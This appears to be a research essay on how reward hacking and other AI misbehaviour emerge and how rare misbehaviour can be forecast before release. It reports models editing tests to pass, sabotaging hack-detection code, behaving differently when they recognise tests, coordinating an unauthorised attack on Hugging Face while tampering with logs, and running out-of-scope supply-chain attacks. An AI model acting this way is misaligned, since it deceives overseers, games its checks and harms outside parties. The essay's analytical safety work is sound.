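In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models combine given numbers to reach a target and write the answer into a small program. They can also cheat by editing the program to make its test pass. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat.

The researchers then trained models on about 15,600 examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of the examples contained cheating, because the researchers had kept every example that passed the test. The models still started reinforcement learning with cheating rates close to zero. In two of them, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, cheating rates peaked at 80% to 90%, and cheating typically became frequent within 100 steps. Cheating never became frequent in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so size alone was a poor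 guide to which models would change.

Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of cheating examples in a set of 2,000. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model ended up cheating about 80% of the time whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%, but it reached that rate sooner with higher shares. A Qwen model of the same size ended up cheating about 19% of the time with a 5% share and about half the time with the higher shares.

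They also ran two of the finished models at different sampling temperatures. The 7-billion-parameter model cheated 96% of the time at temperature zero and 85% at temperature 1. A smaller model, which had learned to cheat without the examples, cheated about 60% of the time at both. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's outputs are more spread out. But if it had a 60% chance of cheating on every problem, then always taking the likeliest option should have brought the rate close to 100%. The steady 60% looks more like a model that reliably cheats on some problems and not on others, perhaps the ones it can't solve. (Temperature zero picks the likeliest token at each step, not the likeliest plan, so this is only suggestive.)

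### Signs before the first hacks

If the rate of hacking stays low until shortly before it rises sharply, something else might change earlier. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tests with three known loopholes. At each saved checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each program was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and how it might pass without solving the task. Two other language models rated the answers.

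The model's answers about correctness improved first, at about step 27, followed by its predictions of the tests at about step 47 and its descriptions of loopholes at about step 103. Hacking stayed above 25% from about step 164 onward and leveled off near 65%. These curves average several runs, so individual runs may have risen more steeply.

The answers also distinguished between checkpoints that behaved alike at first but later diverged. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with low ratings were hacking 5% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 37% for those with high ratings. However, the loopholes were known in advance, and the questions were written to target them.

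At step 180, when the model was hacking about 40% of the time, the researchers switched to a reward based on complete tests. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model's answers about loopholes hardly changed. After 80 steps they brought the flawed tests back, and hacking passed 25% again in 22 steps, versus 164 the first time. Beigi and colleagues link this speed to the knowledge the model had kept, but the higher starting rate is a simpler possible explanation. In the two-action GRPO equation from earlier, starting at 3% instead of about 0.09% would speed up the rise by the same factor. Either way, a 3% rate after a repair was much less reassuring than the same rate in a model that had never learned to hack.

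### From hacking to broader misalignment

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that learning to cheat on coding tasks, a form of reward hacking, can change a model's behavior outside programming. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning where those cheats worked. The model's scores on several tests of misalignment rose abruptly at the point in training when it learned to cheat. In one test, it sabotaged code for detecting reward hacking, although the training had not rewarded sabotage.

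Beigi and colleagues found a similar link using questions that had nothing to do with code. Ratings of the model's answers about loopholes accounted for 77% of the variation in misalignment across checkpoints. Since both rose during training, a shared trend could produce much of that figure. The ratings rose about 40 steps before hacking and about 45 steps before misalignment, so the two behaviors would have changed at nearly the same time, although the exact gaps depend on the thresholds used.

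Misalignment can also arise from ordinary fine-tuning on examples. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes work from 2025 in which models learned the internal directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. It also cites Arnold and Lörch, who found that behavior changed well after a peak in the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the training data push on the network's parameters. A developer can record the gradient at every step without running extra tests, so it might give an early warning.

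A model's awareness of being tested can grow during training too. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning in 2% of cases early in an OpenAI training run and 20.6% later. The rise between those two measurements could have been steady or sudden. The log-odds rose by about 2.5, and a second increase of the same size would bring the rate to about 77%. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, a rise like this could hide an increase in some other behavior.

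### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

Researchers had already argued about sudden changes in what language models can do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on one set of arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters, then improved rapidly.

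Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring often creates the jump. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they found on one large benchmark appeared under two scoring methods, one of which gives no credit unless the whole answer matches. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly. With larger test sets, they also found that small models got some answers fully right.

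Small gains in reliability compound over many steps, as in the earlier 100-step plan. The next table compares the two ways of scoring a 50-step task. If each step succeeds independently with probability s, the whole task succeeds with probability s^50.

| Success per step | Average steps correct | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45 | 0.5% |
| 0.92 | 46 | 1.5% |
| 0.94 | 47 | 4.5% |
| 0.96 | 48 | 13.0% |
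| 0.98 | 49 | 36.4% |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 60.5% |

Partial credit rises 10%, from 45 steps to 49.5, while complete success becomes more than 100 times as common. A developer who ran 100 attempts at 0.90 and counted only complete successes would have a 60% chance of seeing none. Scoring the steps separately would make the later rise much easier to predict.

But the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters. If a theft requires 50 steps to succeed, the victim loses nothing if only 49 do. Partial credit also measures what an agent can do, not what it will choose, so an argmax agent could still switch behavior abruptly while its skills improved smoothly.

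All-or-nothing scoring can't easily explain the sharp drop in the highway case, because average commute time is a graded measure. It is a bigger concern for the ratings that Beigi and colleagues used to forecast hacking, where an answer counted only if it scored at least 4 out of 5 on all three questions. A steady improvement in the answers could therefore have looked sudden.

### Two kinds of run

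Rosie Zhao and colleagues offered another explanation in 2025. They trained many copies of small models, differing only in random seed, on tasks that required handling longer inputs than those in training. At some sizes, the copies split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share of successful copies changed continuously as the models grew, but someone who trained one copy at each size could see either steady progress or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the seeds.

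The same could happen with hacking. Suppose every trained model hacks either 5% or 95% of the time, and the chance of getting a model that hacks 95% of the time is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing sizes. The average rate of hacking then rises in even steps from 14% to 86%. A researcher who trained one model at each size would still have a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump, with every smaller model at 5% and every larger one at 95%. Repeating the experiment would often put the jump at a different size, so a single run could wrongly suggest a critical size. Without knowing how many seeds Pan and colleagues used, we can't rule this out for the sharp drops they found.

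Averaging over seeds can also make sudden changes look gradual. If each run goes from almost no hacking to almost constant hacking within 20 steps, and these jumps are spread evenly between steps 100 and 300, the average climbs steadily for about 200 steps, although a developer watching any single run would have much less warning.

A company that trains one very large model gets one draw from the distribution. If 30% of runs at that size would produce the second kind of model, the average rate of hacking is 32%, but the company's model will hack either 5% or 95% of the time. Ten cheaper runs at a smaller size could help the company estimate the odds, as long as the odds change slowly with size, but the company still could not predict which kind of model its own run would produce.

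## Rates of rare misbehavior in evaluation and deployment

Pre-release tests usually cover hundreds or thousands of decisions, while a popular model may make millions a day. An act too rare to appear in testing can therefore happen daily after release. If behavior changes gradually, such acts are the earliest sign that an agent is approaching a switch.

### The warning interval

Under softmax, the probability of defying is close to exp(Δ/τ) as long as defiance is rare. It reaches one in N when complying is worth about τ ln N points more than defying. If the value gap rises by k points per unit of capability, the warning interval, from the first expected act to the point where the agent defies half the time, is

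warning interval ≈ τ ln N / k.

In the comply/defy example, k is 100. For a million decisions, ln N is 13.8, so at τ = 1 the interval is 0.138 and the first defiant act should come at about c = 0.362. At τ = 0.1 the interval is 0.0138, and the first defiant act should come only at about c = 0.486. At τ = 10 the formula gives an interval of 1.38, which is more than the whole range of c, and the agent defies about once in 150 decisions even when defiance has no chance of success.

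Each tenfold increase in the number of decisions observed lengthens the interval by only 0.023 at τ = 1 and 0.0023 at τ = 0.1. For a million decisions, the interval is about 3.1 times the switch width at any temperature.

Developers observe models one at a time, so an interval helps only if at least one model falls inside it. The table gives the expected number of defiant acts per million decisions for four successive models.

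| c | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.43 | 911 | 0 |
| 0.48 | 119,000 | 0 |
| 0.53 | 953,000 | 1,000,000 |

At τ = 1, the rate of defiance rises with each of the first three models, which gives increasingly strong warning. At τ = 0.1, the same steps in capability take the models from never defying to always defying.

Smaller tests give less warning. Suppose a developer tests each model on 1,000 decisions and then releases it to make a million a day. Once models defy often enough that the developer can expect one defiant act in the tests, the released model will defy about 1,000 times a day. This ratio is the number of daily decisions divided by the number of tests, so it doesn't depend on temperature. Even if 1,000 independent tests show no defiance, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or 3,000 acts a day.

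### Warnings that do damage

The randomness that gives early warning also causes incidents. At τ = 1 and c = 0.45, the agent defies with probability 0.0067. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one defiant act is 1 − (1 − 0.0067)^1000, or 99.9%. The developer can apologize for a rude reply and retrain the model, but a single act that deletes the only copy of a hospital's records may do lasting harm.

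Suppose the developer wants a 99% chance that an agent making a million decisions a day never defies in a whole year. Its probability of defying on any one decision must then stay below about one in 36 billion. An agent with τ = 1 meets this standard up to c = 0.257, one with τ = 0.1 meets it up to c = 0.476, and one with τ = 10 never meets it. A nearly deterministic agent is thus safe to run at much higher capability, but the developer gets far less warning before it switches.

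Early acts of defiance do less harm when most of them fail. If the prize rises tenfold, the two options tie at c = 0.05, so any attempt before the tie has at most a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding. A developer who notices failed attempts could see many before one succeeds. In the original example, where the tie is at c = 0.5, the first expected act at τ = 1 has a 36% chance of succeeding.

### Agents that share what they find

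The 99.9% figure assumes that each decision is independent. That assumption failed badly in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, each working on a cybersecurity test, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to work at OpenAI for a total of six days.

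In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents each ran in a separate sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way to cheat. If they work alone, an average of about one will cheat. If they share everything and copy whatever works, there is a 30% chance that none of them cheats and a 70% chance that all of them do, for an average of about 840. Tests on single agents would reveal the one in 1,000 chance but not the 70% chance that the whole group cheats. A group can also shift abruptly when defiance becomes more rewarding as more agents defy, but here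 sharing information is enough, even if the rewards never change.

A test that finds no defiance is also less reassuring when agents' behavior is correlated. If agents defy in one in 1,000 decisions on average, a developer would almost certainly see some defiance in 10,000 independent decisions. But if agents work in groups of 100 that either all defy or all comply, 10,000 decisions amount to 100 independent ones, and the chance of seeing any defiance falls to about 10%.

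### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A developer can learn more from a small test by measuring the probability of misbehavior instead of counting instances of it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that a response to it shows a given behavior. A prompt that gets a refusal on the first try might still get a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries. Much of the risk at large scale comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues try to forecast the highest probability among many more prompts than they have tested.

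Jones and colleagues rely on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that one of them, the Gumbel distribution, describes the score −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability. They plot the ten highest scores in the test set against the logarithm of the number of prompts, fit a straight line, and extend it.

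This means that −ln p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. If the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the riskiest of 1,000 has 0.001, −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor repeatedly gives probabilities of 0.0056 for 10,000 prompts, 0.021 for 100,000 and 0.054 for a million.

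Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also understated the risk more often, in 72% of forecasts compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

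Most of these probabilities were for one exact sentence, which makes them very small and hard to forecast. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of instructions for roles such as medical or sales assistant, then asked it multiple-choice questions where one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 for questions where no instructions in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

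The forecasts covered deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but testing it at those scales would have cost too much. In the comply/defy example, forecasting accurately from 1,000 decisions to a million would double the notice that testing gives at τ = 1, from 0.069 to 0.138. A fiftyfold error in the rate would move the forecast by 0.039, so even a rough forecast would be useful.

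This all applies to one model and one source of prompts. To forecast the next model, a developer could instead measure the log-odds of an act in successive models and extend the line through them. In the comply/defy example at τ = 1, the log-odds are −20 at c = 0.30 and −15 at c = 0.35, so the line reaches zero at c = 0.50, which is the correct tie point. But the developer would have to measure probabilities as low as two in a billion, and the line stays straight only if training doesn't change the temperature or the payoffs.

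### Simulating a release

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave after its release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content or false claims to have finished a task. After the release, they ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026.

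Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Seven rose and four fell. The largest change was in the rate of extremist content, which rose more than fivefold but remained below 5 in 100,000 replies.

The simulation came closer than the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay the same, in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on average by the preregistered measure. Many rates barely changed, so the old rate was already a good forecast for them, and the simulation added errors of its own. The simulation came closer for eight of the 11 rates that changed substantially and three of the other nine.

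These figures support the smoothing claim only modestly. Average behavior was fairly stable across small steps between closely related models, but most of the categories probably had no abrupt shift in optimal behavior for randomness to smooth out. For example, a reply with hateful content doesn't become more worthwhile for a model as it gets more capable.

Calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking, is more like the comply/defy example. The model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for the answer. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have caught it before that release. Their prediction of its frequency was much less accurate. GPT-5.2 did it in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies, and the simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 35.2, 21 times the prediction.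 A forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of about three.

Williams and colleagues trace this and most of their other large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They calculate that the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold if the two had matched perfectly. They have since corrected a difference in how the model generated its replies, which they believe was the main mismatch. Agents that edit files and use outside services are harder to simulate, because their behavior depends on things the conversation doesn't record.

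Evaluations can still miss very rare misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, the researchers could hope to rule out new kinds of misbehavior only above a rate of about one in 35,000 replies. A system that wrote a million replies a day could misbehave 28 times daily and stay below that limit. The researchers also note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million; the chance of seeing it would be about 10%.

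### Larger steps between models

Some newer models differ from their predecessors by much more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often OpenAI models carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the earlier GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly which systems were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked others.

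The three rates are compatible with a smooth curve, on which a single further release would take the behavior from a minority of runs to most of them. The log-odds rose by 1.8 from Sol to Astra. An equal step back from Sol gives a rate of 1.1%, at which 60 runs would show no attacks about half the time. An equal step forward from Astra gives 72%. However, three models, one of which showed no attacks, are too few to establish the shape of the curve, and the next step may not be the same size.

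In other tests of the same two models, by contrast, Astra misbehaved less than Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation, based on the Hugging Face incident, that tests whether a model will go beyond its authorized target when its task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also says Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace settings. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. However, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol.

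*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this pattern suggests "whack-a-mole" safety training, which removes particular failures but not their cause. The post contrasts the fall to zero in the targeted test with only a two- to threefold fall in realistic work settings, and argues that other explanations are hard to find. That seems too strong, because a model that recognized the targeted test as a test would also score zero. But the results are inconsistent with a single tendency that fell by the same amount everywhere. The drop from 73 flags to 34 lowers the log-odds by about 0.8, and an equal change in log-odds would have lowered the 48% rate to 30%, not to zero. Meanwhile, the rate in AISI's test rose. A developer therefore has to choose a test before placing these two models on one curve of misbehavior against capability.

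Abilities can change even faster than rates of misbehavior. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network that AISI built with strong defenses. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to take over the network in every run, while GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The network had no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. If c in the comply/defy example were the chance of taking over this network, it would still have risen from near zero to near one in a single release. At τ = 1, the warning interval for a million decisions is 0.138 wide, and no released model would have fallen inside it.

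The all-or-nothing score did not record partial progress, which might have given some warning. The median time needed to succeed also fell gradually, from 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, but a developer could measure it only after a model had succeeded.

If no earlier model showed a behavior, there is no earlier rate from which to extrapolate. After agents in one of AISI's own cybersecurity tests took unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 2026, AISI described the behavior as "possible, sustained, and new". IT Brief UK reports that the institute attributed it to an agent persistently pursuing its assigned objective. If that is right, the behavior was more like the result of a long search for a plan than a random slip, so lowering the agent's temperature might not have prevented it.

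### Time to respond, or time to get used to it

The most obvious benefit of a gradual rise is that it gives people time to act. If capability c rises by 0.1 a year, a warning interval of 0.138 lasts almost 17 months and one of 0.0138 lasts about seven weeks. If c rises twice as fast, they last half as long.

The aftermath of the Hugging Face attack partly supports this reading. OpenAI built a test for the behavior the attack exposed, and its next major model passed. However, AISI's simulations found related behavior at a higher rate than before, so the response may have addressed only part of the problem. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's investigators called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If so, developers can't count on a long series of small incidents to learn from.

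Developers can also get used to misbehavior that rises slowly, because each model looks acceptable next to the one before. Suppose a company releases a model only if no harmful act is more than twice as common as in its predecessor. An act that starts at one in a million and becomes 1.9 times as common with each release will never block a release under this rule. After ten releases, it happens about 613 times in a million. A fixed limit of ten in a million would have blocked the fourth release.

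Data from Williams and colleagues provide a partial check on whether such drift occurs. The table lists six of the rates they measured in real use, per 100,000 replies.

| Type of content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
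| Help with violent crime | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |

Graphic violence comes closest to a worrying pattern in which gradual increases add up to a large one. Its rate never rose by more than about half from one model to the next, but it was 1.8 times as high in the last model as in the first. The rate of help with non-violent crime fell just as steadily. Across the nine types of disallowed content with figures for all four models, six rates were higher in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5 and three were lower, so there was no general drift in one direction. Users' requests also changed over those months, which may explain some of the changes in the rates.

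Small increases are easy to miss in such data. In the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Some of this weekly variation may come from updates to ChatGPT's instructions and other adjustments after release. A developer who saw a rate rise by a fifth could reasonably attribute it to ordinary fluctuation, and might do so again with the next model.

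Whether a gradual rise helps therefore depends a good deal on what the developer decides beforehand. If the developer sets a limit on the absolute rate before the first cases appear, a slow rise that reaches the limit is a reason to stop. But if the developer only compares each model with the previous one, a slow rise may never trigger a response. It would also help to know how the behavior arose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether misbehavior emerged suddenly and whether particular training runs reinforced it. Neither can be determined from a rate measured in finished models.

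### When a model recognizes the test

Any forecast based on tests relies on the model behaving the same way when it isn't being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A model must recognize a test before it can deliberately behave differently in it, but it can also recognize a test without changing its behavior.

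If a comply/defy agent recognizes 99% of tests and always complies in those, the measured rate of defiance is a hundredth of the real rate. A developer who runs 1,000 tests should then expect the first defiant act when the real rate is 10%, rather than 0.1% as when the agent recognizes no tests. At τ = 1, this moves the first warning from c = 0.431 to c = 0.478, where the switch is already under way.

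The measured rate can fall while the real rate rises. If the real rate doubles from 1% to 2% while the share of tests the model recognizes grows from 50% to 80%, the measured rate falls from 0.5% to 0.4%. This could happen in practice because models can become more aware of being tested during training. Developers can look for this awareness in a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI (2026) notes in its GPT-6 Astra system card that it currently measures reasoning about grading and monitoring only when the model puts it into words.

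A model that recognizes a test might also misbehave more in it than in deployment, since it might attack targets more readily if it believed they were imaginary. AISI considers the model's awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its Astra results. After reviewing transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI still concluded that the model could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

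In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and judged that none gave strong grounds to expect its results to hold in real use. They add that a sufficiently realistic test of the most dangerous behaviors may be impossible to run responsibly.

Simulated releases do better on this point because they start from real conversations. In Williams and colleagues' study, the rate at which GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognizing a test differed by at most a factor of 2.6 between simulated and real conversations. The researchers could also compare their predictions with what happened after release. This comparison can reveal prediction errors only once the model is in use, and only for acts that the automated checks can detect.
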